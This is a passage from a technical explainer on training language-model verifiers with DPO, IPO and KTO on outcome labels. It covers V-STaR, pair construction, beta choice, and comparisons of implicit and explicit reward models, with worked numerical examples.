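$$P(y^{+} \text{ beats } y^{-}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Equal rewards give each text a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Both texts answer the same input, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and subtracting one from the other removes it. The DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the observed preferences:

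$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^{+},\,y^{-})}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^{+}) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^{-})\big)\Big]$$

This is the binary cross-entropy loss from the 2021 verifiers, applied to predicting which of two texts is preferred. For each pair, a training step needs the log-probability of each text under the trained model and under the frozen reference. Training needs no separate reward model or new samples.

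Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards give the same preferences, and the same best model, whenever they differ by an amount that depends only on the input. This amount cancels within each pair, so the pairs teach the model to compare texts for one input but don't set a common scale across inputs. A higher implicit reward on one problem than on another therefore isn't evidence that the first text is more likely to be correct.

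### What one update does

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^{-}) - \hat r_\theta(x,y^{+})\big)}_{\text{weight}}\,\big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^{+} \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^{-} \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each update pushes the probability of the chosen text up and that of the rejected text down. The push is stronger for pairs where the rejected text still has the higher implicit reward.

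Suppose that, partway through training with $\beta = 0.1$, the model gives a chosen rationale a log-probability 2 nats higher than the reference model does, and gives the rejected one a log-probability 3 nats lower. Their implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.474$, down from $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ at the start of training, when the model was identical to the reference model. The gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.378$, down from 0.5. If the chosen rationale had instead fallen by 3 nats and the rejected one had risen by 2, the weight would have increased to 0.622.

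The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues tried raising the log-probability of preferred texts and lowering that of rejected ones without it. On a summarisation task, the model produced long strings of the word "when".

The margin measures change from the reference model, so a positive margin doesn't mean the correct rationale is now more probable than the wrong one. If the reference model gave the wrong rationale a 10-nat advantage, the wrong rationale in the pair above is still 5 nats ahead, even though DPO counts the pair as correctly ranked.

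### Choosing beta

For the same pair, with the chosen text up 2 nats and the rejected one down 3, different values of $\beta$ give:

| $\beta$ | Margin | Loss | Weight | Gap in nats at which the weight falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.668 | 0.488 | 220 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.079 | 0.076 | 4.4 |

The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the model must move from the reference model before the loss becomes small and its gradient fades. The gradient is also multiplied by $\beta$, but common optimisers rescale gradients, which largely removes the effect of this factor.

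A gap of 22 nats multiplies the odds between two texts by about 3.5 billion, but in long texts it can come from small changes in the probability of each token. If both rationales are 200 tokens long and the chosen one gains 11 nats while the rejected one loses 11, the average token's probability has changed by only 5 or 6%.

Rafailov and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation, with little tuning. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, also used 0.1 to train a 32-billion-parameter judge. The exact value may not matter much on simple tasks. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained the small model GPT-2 to recognise whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy was 89.72%, 89.75% and 89.69% with $\beta$ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. However,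 they ran each setting only once, and the loss they give omits the reference model, so this is weak evidence about how $\beta$ limits drift from that model.

### Making pairs from outcome labels

DPO needs pairs of samples for the same input, but each outcome label applies to a single sample. The usual method is to pair every correct sample with every incorrect one, as Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did with solutions in *V-STaR*. If a verifier judges Tim's 42-dollar solution eight times and gives three correct "No" verdicts and five incorrect "Yes" verdicts, this produces 3 × 5 = 15 pairs.

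If $k$ of $n$ samples are correct, they form $k(n-k)$ pairs of one correct and one incorrect sample, so there are no pairs when all the samples are correct or all are incorrect. A full ranking gives more pairs. Rafailov and colleagues ranked four samples per input using scores from a sentiment classifier and got six pairs per input, whereas binary labels on four samples give at most four.

If the verifier is right on an input with probability $a$, and the samples are independent, then

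$$\text{expected pairs} = n(n-1)\,a(1-a), \qquad P(\text{at least one pair}) = 1 - a^{n} - (1-a)^{n}$$

With eight samples, an input that the verifier gets right half the time yields 14 pairs on average. An input it gets right 90% of the time yields about 5 on average and has a 43% chance of yielding none. At 99%, the chance of getting any pair is below 8%. A developer who wants more pairs therefore needs harder inputs or more samples.

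Yu and colleagues chose harder inputs. They had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers with known winners, then swapped the order of the answers and asked again. Comparisons that GPT-4o got right both times went into the SFT data. For each of the others, they sampled six judgements from their own fine-tuned model and split the judgements by whether the verdict matched the known winner. Doubling the number of pairs from about 20,000 made no clear difference.

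Crossing also makes the lucky verdicts from the previous section a bigger problem. Take the simple verifier that reliably judges 60% of its inputs and guesses on the rest. The inputs it judges reliably give only correct verdicts, so every pair comes from an input where it guessed. Lucky verdicts make up 25% of the verdicts that pass an outcome filter, but all of the chosen texts in the DPO pairs. Real verifiers also make mistakes on problems they mostly understand, and those mistakes make good pairs. But the inputs that contribute the most pairs are those where the verdict is correct about half the time, and there the chosen rationale may be no better than the rejected one.

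Keeping a fixed number of pairs per input stops inputs the model gets right about half the time from dominating. It also avoids training repeatedly on the same few texts, since each correct verdict in the 15 pairs above appears five times. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, used only one pair per input when training small critics to advise coding agents. They sampled ten critiques from the fine-tuned critic and had a language model pick the best and the worst. They kept the pair only if the best critique was both correct and clear and the worst failed on at least one of the two. Adding DPO on these pairs raised the share of coding tasks solved by 0.6 to 5.0 percentage points over SFT alone, across six agents. Checking pairs with a language model takes more compute than using an answer key and depends on the model's judgement, but it can reject a pair whose chosen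 critique is right for bad reasons.

### Which samples to pair

The most useful rejected text often nearly matches the chosen text. If two rationales start with the same 50 tokens, those tokens add the same amount to both log-probabilities and cancel in the loss. The training signal starts where the rationales differ, for example where the price of Tim's bundle is 16 dollars in one and 8 in the other. If the rejected rationale is half as long or in another format, the model can lower the loss by learning about length or format instead of the mistake.

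Solutions can also be easy or hard to judge. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained verifiers to pick the one fully correct program from a list of two to five. The wrong programs passed fewer than half of the tests in the training lists, and 70 to 90% of them in a separate set of harder evaluation lists. Because each list has exactly one correct program, the label is unambiguous, and random choice succeeds 32% of the time on average.

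It makes sense to sample both texts from the model that is about to be trained, so that training addresses wrong verdicts the model actually gives. Lowering the probability of a text it would never write changes little about its behaviour. The derivation also assumes that the texts come from the reference model. When Rafailov and colleagues had to use preference data from an unknown model, they first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred texts to bring the reference closer to the data.

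If a stronger model writes all the chosen rationales and the verifier writes all the rejected ones, authorship predicts the label perfectly, and the verifier can lower its loss by copying the stronger model's style. Feng and Yang's second task had the same structure, pairing real Shakespeare sonnets with GPT-2's continuations. A developer training a verifier can reduce the problem by using chosen and rejected rationales from both models.

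Samples drawn from the model before DPO become less representative of its outputs as training proceeds. Venkatkrishna and colleagues found that fresh samples were the main source of improvement for small verifiers but mattered less for those with 14 billion parameters.

### Labels that never disagree

The Bradley-Terry model describes comparisons in which the better option sometimes loses. If 80% of people prefer one summary to another, the reward gap between them is $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$. If 99% do, the gap is 4.6. If everyone does, no finite gap is large enough. Nearly every pair labelled from an answer key falls in this last category, as with Tim's 42-dollar solution, where "No" always beats "Yes".

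With such labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it has no minimum at any finite margin. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that when one text is always preferred to another, the best model under the DPO objective gives the rejected text zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. The KL penalty in the objective from which DPO is derived therefore has no effect on that endpoint.

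The original reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one, so the gap between them is 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best compromise therefore increases the difference in log-probability between the two texts by exactly 10 nats relative to the reference model. Under Bradley-Terry, a reward gap of 1 would mean that the correct verdict wins 73% of the time. In the labels it always wins, so DPO on outcome pairs pushes the gap towards infinity and, if run to convergence, solves a different problem from the one in the derivation.

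Human preference data can have the same problem. Most datasets contain only one label per pair, so the recorded preference is always unanimous. Even with three raters and a true preference rate of 80%, all three pick the favourite about half the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the older approach, which trains a separate reward model before RL, partly avoids the problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from reaching the extreme values that fit the data best. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

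A real run may stop well short of the extreme. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, so under plain gradient descent the margin increases only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Developers also stop early. Yu and colleagues, for example, made two passes over their pairs at a low learning rate. The experiments of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues ran for 18,000 training steps on three or four possible answers with freely adjustable probabilities, whereas a language model shares its parameters across all texts and can't adjust each probability separately. Their result shows the direction in which training pushes, but not how much it harms a verifier after one or two passes.

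Ordinary classifiers face the same pressure towards certainty and often work well. If the output is a single label with no rationale, and $p$ is the probability of the right one, then the DPO loss with $\beta = 1$ and an evenly split reference model is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = -\log p$$

which is exactly the SFT loss. Feng and Yang's question-matching task is close to this case, and DPO without any SFT came within half a point of SFT there, 89.46% against 89.87%. Long rationales are riskier. Two labels share all the probability, so pushing one down must push the other up. Two rationales out of billions don't, and the margin between them can grow while both become less probable.

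### IPO sets a target for the margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's ever-falling loss with a squared distance from a fixed target:

$$L_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y^{+} \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{+} \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^{-} \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{-} \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}\right]$$

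Here $\tau$ plays the role of $\beta$. With $\tau = 0.05$, the target gap is 10 nats, and the loss pushes a pair's gap back down if it exceeds that. In the IPO paper's simplest example, the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers, and one is always preferred. DPO drives the preferred answer's probability to 1 for any $\beta$, whereas IPO stops at $\sigma(0.5/\tau)$, which is 0.62 for $\tau = 1$ and 0.993 for $\tau = 0.1$.

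IPO suits outcome labels better than its general motivation suggests. With a reward of 1 or 0, every correct-incorrect pair has the same reward gap, so the optimum of the penalised objective separates every pair by the same $1/\beta$ nats. IPO's fixed target equals this separation when $\tau = \beta/2$.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that IPO, which trains towards a fixed target, can reach zero loss on a pair while the wrong text remains more probable. This happens when the reference model favoured the wrong text by more than the target, so the pairs that most need correcting are the most likely to be affected. For example, if the reference model put a wrong "Yes" rationale 12 nats ahead and the target is 10, the "Yes" rationale is still 2 nats ahead at zero loss.

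IPO also controls only the gap between the log-probabilities of the two texts in a pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that neither IPO nor DPO limits how far each text's own probability moves from its value under the reference model. Both log-probabilities could fall by 50 nats without changing either loss.

### KTO uses labels one at a time

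Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, removed the need for pairs. They named their method Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose theory of how people value gains and losses inspired it. Each text needs only a label of desirable or undesirable, which is what an outcome label provides. With $\ell = \log\left(p_\theta(y \mid x)/p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$, the loss for one text is

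$$\lambda^{+}\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(\ell - z_0))\big) \;\text{ if correct}, \qquad \lambda^{-}\big(1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - \ell))\big) \;\text{ if incorrect}$$

The reference point $z_0$ estimates how far the whole model has drifted, measured as a KL divergence. A correct text lowers the loss by gaining more than this drift. Here, SFT on the correct samples comes first, and in that case Ethayarajh and colleagues expect $z_0$ to fall quickly to about zero, and developers can set it to zero.

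KTO can train on inputs whose sampled verdicts are all right or all wrong. If a verifier accepts a wrong solution in all eight samples, KTO can use them as eight negative examples, whereas DPO can't form a preference pair. The weights $\lambda^{+}$ and $\lambda^{-}$ correct for an imbalance between right and wrong verdicts. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight on desirable texts be 1 to 1.5 times that on undesirable ones. For a verifier that is right 80% of the time, this means weighting each wrong verdict about 2.7 to 4 times as heavily as each right one.

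KTO doesn't set a finite target, so its loss also keeps falling as a wrong text's probability approaches zero. It differs more from DPO in how it treats examples the model gets badly wrong. For a DPO pair with a margin of −5, the weight is 0.993, against a maximum of 1. For a correct text with $\beta(\ell - z_0) = -5$, the corresponding KTO factor is $\sigma(-5)\,\sigma(5) \approx 0.007$, against a maximum of 0.25. DPO therefore gives the most weight to the cases that most contradict the model, while KTO gives them almost none. KTO's low weight helps if the label is wrong but hurts if the case is hard and correctly labelled.

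Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for binary, imbalanced labels, and expect DPO to do better on preference pairs with little noise. Outcome labels on verdicts fit both descriptions, because they are binary and because pairing correct samples with incorrect ones gives preference pairs whose verdicts have been checked against the answer key. The noise is mostly in the rationales, since a sample can be labelled correct even if the verifier guessed or missed an error. This is a reason to use KTO or to filter the pairs more strictly.

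The experiments in "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" tend to favour KTO. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on AI-rated chatbot answers solved 53.5% of GSM8K problems with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. On another model, KTO matched DPO even with up to 90% of the desirable texts discarded. However, these models were generators trained on noisy preferences, and DPO could do better than KTO for a verifier trained on labels from an answer key.

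## Scoring an answer by its likelihood or by a written verdict

Fine-tuning on positive samples and then running DPO can produce two different kinds of verifier. A likelihood verifier is trained on solutions and scores a new solution by the probability the model assigns to it. In a generative verifier, the training samples are verdicts, and the model reads a solution and writes a judgement of it. Because both use the same loss functions, it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about the other.

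### Tim's problem in both designs

To build a likelihood verifier, a developer first fine-tunes a model on correct solutions, which teaches it to solve problems, and then trains it with DPO. In the DPO pair for Tim's cable bill, the input is the problem alone, the chosen text is a solution ending in 34, and the rejected text is the one ending in 42. To score a new solution, the developer runs it through the model and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the model doesn't have to write anything.

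Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and three solutions have these log-probabilities, in nats:

| Solution | Reference model | After DPO | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 dollars, usual wording | −40 | −41 | −0.1 |
| 42 dollars | −37 | −49 | −1.2 |
| 34 dollars, unusual wording | −55 | −52 | +0.3 |

The reference model gives the wrong solution a higher likelihood than either right one. After DPO, the right solution in the usual wording has the highest likelihood, but the one in unusual wording still ranks below the wrong one. Ranking by implicit reward, which DPO trains, puts both right solutions first.

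A generative verifier takes the 42-dollar solution as part of its input. The chosen rationale accounts for the word "each" and ends in "No", while the rejected rationale fails to account for it and ends in "Yes".

The score is the probability of "Yes", averaged over several rationales. Four rationales on the 42-dollar solution might give 0.02, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.92, an average of 0.25, where the last is high because that rationale misses the mistake. If the 34-dollar solution averages 0.95, it ranks higher. Unusual wording should affect this score less than a likelihood score, because the verifier only has to interpret the solution correctly, not assign it a high probability.

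Written verdicts take far more compute to produce than likelihood scores. Zhang and colleagues tested their verifiers on 16 solutions per GSM8K problem and generated 32 rationales for each solution, for a total of 512 per problem. A likelihood verifier would need 16 passes and would generate no text. But a generative verifier gives people an explanation they can check.

A verdict written as text can also be too coarse for ranking. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) compares verifiers for proofs in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step. Verifiers that wrote their scores as text lost precision because the text allowed only certain values. A model with a separate scoring head gave precise scores but no critique. The paper's method keeps the critique while reducing the rounding, and ranked 84.6% of pairs correctly,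 against 81.2% for the scoring head. Using the probability of "Yes" instead of the written word avoids much of this problem.

### V-STaR

Hosseini and colleagues introduced the likelihood verifier trained with DPO. They were extending STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, a 2022 method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions and throws the wrong ones away. V-STaR uses the wrong ones to train a verifier:

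1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the solutions that come with the benchmark. This model is the first generator and also the reference model for DPO.
2. Sample 16 solutions per training problem from the current generator and label them by final answer or test suite.
3. Add the correct solutions to the generator's training data, and add all the solutions to the verifier's data.
4. Fine-tune a new generator on the enlarged data, starting again from the pretrained weights. Repeat from step 2 until there have been three rounds of sampling.
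5. Pair each correct solution with each incorrect one for the same problem, and run DPO on the pairs, starting from the reference model.

For code, the first round of samples came from a pretrained model that had seen three worked examples in its prompt.

This differs slightly from the recipe. The sampled correct solutions are used to fine-tune the generator. The verifier starts from a model fine-tuned only on the benchmark's own solutions, and is trained on sampled correct solutions only as the chosen texts in DPO pairs.

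Hosseini and colleagues trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA2 and CodeLLaMA on GSM8K and on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. They also tested the models, without further training, on 150 of the easiest competition problems from MATH and on HumanEval, another programming benchmark. V-STaR beat earlier self-improvement and verification methods by 6 to 17 percentage points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in code.

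Part of that gain comes from extra attempts, because V-STaR chose the best of 64 solutions while the self-improvement methods without a verifier got one attempt per problem. But three rounds of V-STaR also beat a version that drew all 48 samples per problem in a single round and chose the best of 64, which is a fairer comparison. This is probably because later generators make subtler mistakes, which give the verifier harder negatives. A fourth round on MBPP added only 0.3 points. Using the verifier to select which correct solutions entered the training data gave no substantial gain.

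A likelihood verifier can still write solutions, so Hosseini and colleagues tracked how well it verified and how well it solved problems during DPO. Its accuracy when choosing among 64 solutions rose sharply within 2,000 updates, but the share of problems it solved in one attempt began to fall after a few updates. The DPO loss depends on how well the model separates the correct solutions it is given from the incorrect ones, which can improve while the model's own solutions get worse, so V-STaR needs a separate generator.

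### Raw likelihood or likelihood ratio

Hosseini and colleagues trained V-STaR's verifier with DPO, whose loss uses the ratio of the verifier's likelihood to the reference model's. At test time they ranked solutions by the verifier's likelihood $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ alone. Zhang and colleagues later compared this likelihood with the ratio as a score and found that the likelihood selected better solutions.

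This is odd, because the derivation of DPO says that the ratio is the reward. Rearranging the definition of the implicit reward suggests an explanation:

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \log p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y)}{\beta}$$

The raw score is what DPO learned plus the reference model's log-likelihood. The reference model has trained on correct solutions, so its likelihoods probably contain some information about correctness. If DPO has learned the reward imperfectly, adding this information may help.

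Scoring by likelihood also introduces unwanted preferences, such as a bias towards short solutions, because every extra token lowers the raw score. If the average token costs 0.2 nats, a correct solution of 90 tokens scores 6 nats below an equally good one of 60 tokens. The ratio removes much of this penalty, because a long solution is unlikely under both models. The two papers' results suggest that the added information outweighed the bias on their tasks, but the reverse could be true for solutions that vary a lot in length or style.

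### Measuring best-of-k

Researchers usually estimate a verifier's selection accuracy by averaging over many random draws of solutions. Hosseini and colleagues replaced the repeated draws with a formula. They generate $N$ solutions once and sort them from highest to lowest score. Let $c_j$ be 1 if the solution in place $j$ is correct and 0 if not. If there are no ties, the probability $A(k)$ that the best of $k$ solutions drawn from these $N$ is correct is

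$$A(k) = \binom{N}{k}^{-1}\left[c_1\binom{N-1}{k-1} + c_2\binom{N-2}{k-1} + \dots + c_{N-k+1}\binom{k-1}{k-1}\right]$$

The coefficient of each $c_j$ is the number of draws in which solution $j$ wins, meaning draws that contain solution $j$ and otherwise only lower-ranked solutions.

Suppose four solutions to Tim's problem, from highest score to lowest, are right, wrong, right and wrong. Of the six possible pairs, the first solution has the higher score in three, the second in two and the third in one, so best-of-2 accuracy is (3 + 1)/6, or 67%. Choosing one solution at random would be right 50% of the time, and choosing the highest-scoring of all four would always be right.

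If the verifier swaps the top two, the order becomes wrong, right, right, wrong. Best-of-2 accuracy is then (2 + 1)/6 = 50%, best-of-3 is 25%, and best-of-4 is zero. Accuracy falls because a larger draw is more likely to include the highest-scoring solution, which is wrong.

Hosseini and colleagues applied the formula to 128 solutions per problem and averaged over problems. V-STaR's accuracy levelled off at about $k = 16$. On GSM8K it beat majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, by a wide margin up to 64 solutions and a slightly smaller one beyond that. The formula removes the noise from random draws, but a different set of 128 solutions would still give a somewhat different result.

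### Two papers with opposite results

Hosseini and colleagues also trained a discriminative verifier, in the style of the 2021 procedure, on the same solutions as a one-round V-STaR verifier. It stopped making good use of additional candidates after four on GSM8K, and it fell behind the DPO verifier on MBPP when there were more than 16 candidates. They concluded that DPO was the better way to train a verifier.

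Zhang and colleagues got the opposite result a few months later. They trained likelihood verifiers with DPO, following V-STaR, and these did worse than both discriminative and generative verifiers. Extra reasoning at test time can't explain this, because the simplest generative verifier, which outputs only "Yes" or "No", also beat DPO. Inexperience with the method probably doesn't explain it either, because Hosseini, V-STaR's first author, ran the DPO and discriminative baselines for the later paper.

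V-STaR's discriminative baseline was probably weak, since it stopped improving at four candidates, while the 2021 discriminative verifier kept improving on GSM8K up to about 400. One possible reason is that all of V-STaR's models used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. A discriminative verifier has to learn a new kind of output, and these matrices may not change the model enough for that. A likelihood verifier reuses the model's existing output layer.

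Zhang and colleagues mention no such adapters, and they tuned their baselines carefully. They searched over six learning rates, three weight decay settings and four dropout settings for the discriminative verifier. They tried four learning rates and five values of $\beta$ for DPO, and chose $\beta = 0.1$. The best learning rate for the discriminative verifier was the lowest they tried, so a lower one might have widened its lead.

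The papers also used different models and solutions. V-STaR's verifiers judged solutions from generators built on the same pretrained models. On GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues used Gemma verifiers to judge solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro, and likelihood scores may be less accurate when another model's phrasing is unfamiliar. But DPO verifiers also did badly on their two word-manipulation tasks, where Gemma-2B both wrote and judged the solutions. Those tests used longer word lists than the training data, which could have hurt DPO separately.

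Neither paper trained both kinds of verifier with and without LoRA, which would be the obvious test. The later comparison is stronger because its baselines were better tuned. V-STaR's result may still hold for developers who can only use LoRA, but it doesn't show that a DPO verifier generally beats a discriminative one.

### Why likelihood scores depend on wording

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism that would put likelihood verifiers at a disadvantage. The paper compares implicit reward models, which score a text by DPO's implicit reward, with explicit ones, which have a separate scoring head. Both start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss, so they differ only in how they compute the score.

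A language model converts the text it has read into a list of numbers called a hidden representation, written $h$ here. An explicit model's score is $r(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y)$, where $u$ is a list of learned weights. Razin and colleagues asked how one training step on a pair changes the score of some other text $\bar y$ for an input $\bar x$. If the hidden representations stay fixed and the learning rate $\eta$ is small, an explicit score changes by

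$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, w\; h(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big(h(x,y^{+}) - h(x,y^{-})\big)$$

Here $w$ is the same weight as in the DPO gradient. The unseen text's score rises if its representation is closer to that of the chosen text than to that of the rejected one. Hidden representations tend to encode meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of the chosen text usually rises too.

For an implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of token positions, and each term has a coefficient that depends on the exact tokens. If the unseen text has token $a$ after context $A$, and the chosen text has token $b$ after context $B$, the coefficient is

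$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - p(a \mid B) - p(b \mid A) + \sum_{v} p(v \mid A)\,p(v \mid B)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise. Suppose that after "the bundle", a model gives "costs" and "is" a probability of 0.5 each in both contexts. If both solutions use "costs", then $\rho = 1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5$. If the chosen solution uses "costs" and the unseen one uses "is", then $\rho = -0.5$. A step that makes "the bundle costs 16" more likely therefore makes "the bundle is 16" less likely, although both are correct. The two words compete for the same probability, and the closer they are to being interchangeable, the more directly they compete. Terms from the rejected text have the opposite sign, so a reworded version of a wrong solution can gain.

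A theorem in the paper covers the extreme case where every response is one token long, the hidden representations are fixed and both models can fit the training data perfectly. On pairs of tokens that never appeared as responses in training, the implicit model's accuracy stays at 50%, however long it trains. Each training pair changes only the parts of the output layer for its own two tokens, so two unseen tokens keep the log-odds they had under the reference model and their implicit rewards are equal. An explicit model can rank the unseen tokens correctly if their representations separate good from bad in the same direction as the training examples do.

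Real solutions are much longer than one token, and real training changes the hidden representations. Razin and colleagues therefore tested the idea by training all the weights of four small language models. The models learned to prefer four fixed phrases that agree with a statement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", over four that disagree. Implicit and explicit models both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly", the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had made the implicit models rank paraphrases in the wrong order, as negative coefficients predict. The training set was unusually narrow, though, and varied solutions should cause less severe errors.

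### Results on chat and mathematics

Razin and colleagues then trained six models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on realistic data. One set of runs used chat responses from UltraFeedback, and another used maths solutions from RewardMATH. They also tested generative verifiers that answer only "Yes" or "No", trained with SFT. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each kind ranked correctly, averaged over the six models:

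| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit | "Yes" or "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same source | 75.2 | 64.6 | 71.4 |
| Chat | Same source, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 | 66.6 |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 | 61.6 |
| Maths | Same source | 97.1 | 97.2 | 97.9 |
| Maths | Another maths set | 98.8 | 51.5 | 91.8 |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 | 56.3 |

The fifth row shows a worrying result for anyone training a maths verifier. The implicit models did as well as the others on held-out problems from their own source, but no better than chance on a different set of maths solutions. The explicit models did slightly better on this second set than on their own source, so it may contain an easy cue that the implicit models missed.

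Although implicit models did worse elsewhere, they beat explicit models by about 10 points on maths and code after training on chat. Razin and colleagues don't explain this result, so sensitivity to wording can't be the only difference between the two kinds of model. They did rule out two other explanations for why implicit models did worse elsewhere: implicit rewards depend on the hidden representations at every token instead of only the last, and they subtract a reference model's log-probability. The gap remained when the researchers gave an explicit model the representations of all the tokens, and when they removed the reference model from an implicit one. The second test matters for V-STaR because its scores also leave out the reference model.

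Earlier results on chat and summarisation show the same pattern, with smaller differences. Lin, Seto and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on three sets of preferences in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), and tested them on data from the same source and from five others. On the same source, the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons, about even. On the other sources it won more than 90%, with an average lead of 3 percentage points and a maximum of 7.

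The papers disagree about the size of the gap on familiar data. Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points on UltraFeedback, while Lin and colleagues found gaps from almost nothing to 2.7 points. The amount of data may explain the difference, because Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs and Lin and colleagues on about 100,000. With more examples, an implicit model is trained on more ways of phrasing the same thing.

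Lin and colleagues didn't train on reasoning problems, and their few results on reasoning are mixed. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, the implicit version of their 2-billion-parameter model scored about 12 points higher than the explicit one after training on one dataset, but 5 and 11 points lower after training on the other two. They also used each kind of model to label new pairs for further rounds of DPO. After two rounds, the chat model trained on the explicit model's labels beat GPT-4 in 13.9% of comparisons, compared with 11.1% for the one trained on the implicit model's labels.

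*RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark, shows a larger difference. A chat model trained with DPO ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly by its implicit reward, while four explicit reward models scored between 61.9% and 70.0%. This result is harder to interpret because the models differ in training data as well as design, and developers built the DPO model for chat, not for judging answers.

Implicit rewards can nevertheless work well in mathematics. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) reports that models scoring solutions by a likelihood ratio, trained only on outcome labels, beat its baselines on MATH. Cross-entropy on individual labels worked especially well as the loss. The ratio also has a useful property that a single score from a scoring head lacks, which is that it adds up over tokens:

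$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Adding up the token scores in one step gives a score for that step. In Tim's wrong solution, a sharp drop in score at the step that gives the bundle's cost as 8 dollars would locate the mistake, even though the training labels covered only final answers. In the paper's experiments, training on additional step labels brought no further improvement. The training problems also needed to be relevant to the intended task, which fits the finding that implicit rewards can fail on unfamiliar solutions.

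### Does a likelihood verifier have to be a good solver?

Some researchers had suggested another explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards, which is that a likelihood verifier might have to learn to find solutions in order to check them. Its score is also its probability of writing the solution, and finding a solution is often harder than checking one.

Razin and colleagues proved that a model can verify solutions accurately by its implicit reward without being able to generate correct ones reliably. Suppose we multiply a reference model's probability of each correct solution by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Every correct solution now has an implicit reward exactly $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. With $\delta = \beta$, the multiplier is about 2.72, so a model that solves a problem one time in a million can become a perfect verifier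 for it while still solving it fewer than three times in a million.

They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are easy to check but hard to find. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters to prefer valid cycles to invalid ones in networks of 10 points. The trained model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. But the trained model produced no valid cycles when asked to write one for each network.

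The proof depends on dividing by the reference model's likelihood, which V-STaR doesn't do. If raw likelihood ranked every correct solution above every incorrect one, the model's most probable solution would have to be correct. Such a model would be close to solving the problem, although finding its most probable text could still be hard. Best-of-N requires less, since the verifier has to rank only the solutions the generator wrote. In V-STaR's measurements, selection by raw likelihood also improved while the verifier got worse at solving problems, so poor solving is unlikely to be the main limit there either.

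### What carries over to written verdicts

A generative verifier reads the solution as input, so its score doesn't depend directly on how likely the model is to write those words itself. The main objection to implicit rewards therefore doesn't apply to these scores. Results from Razin and colleagues support this. Their "Yes" or "No" verifiers ranked the paraphrased agreements perfectly and scored 91.8% on the unfamiliar maths set, where implicit reward models were at chance.

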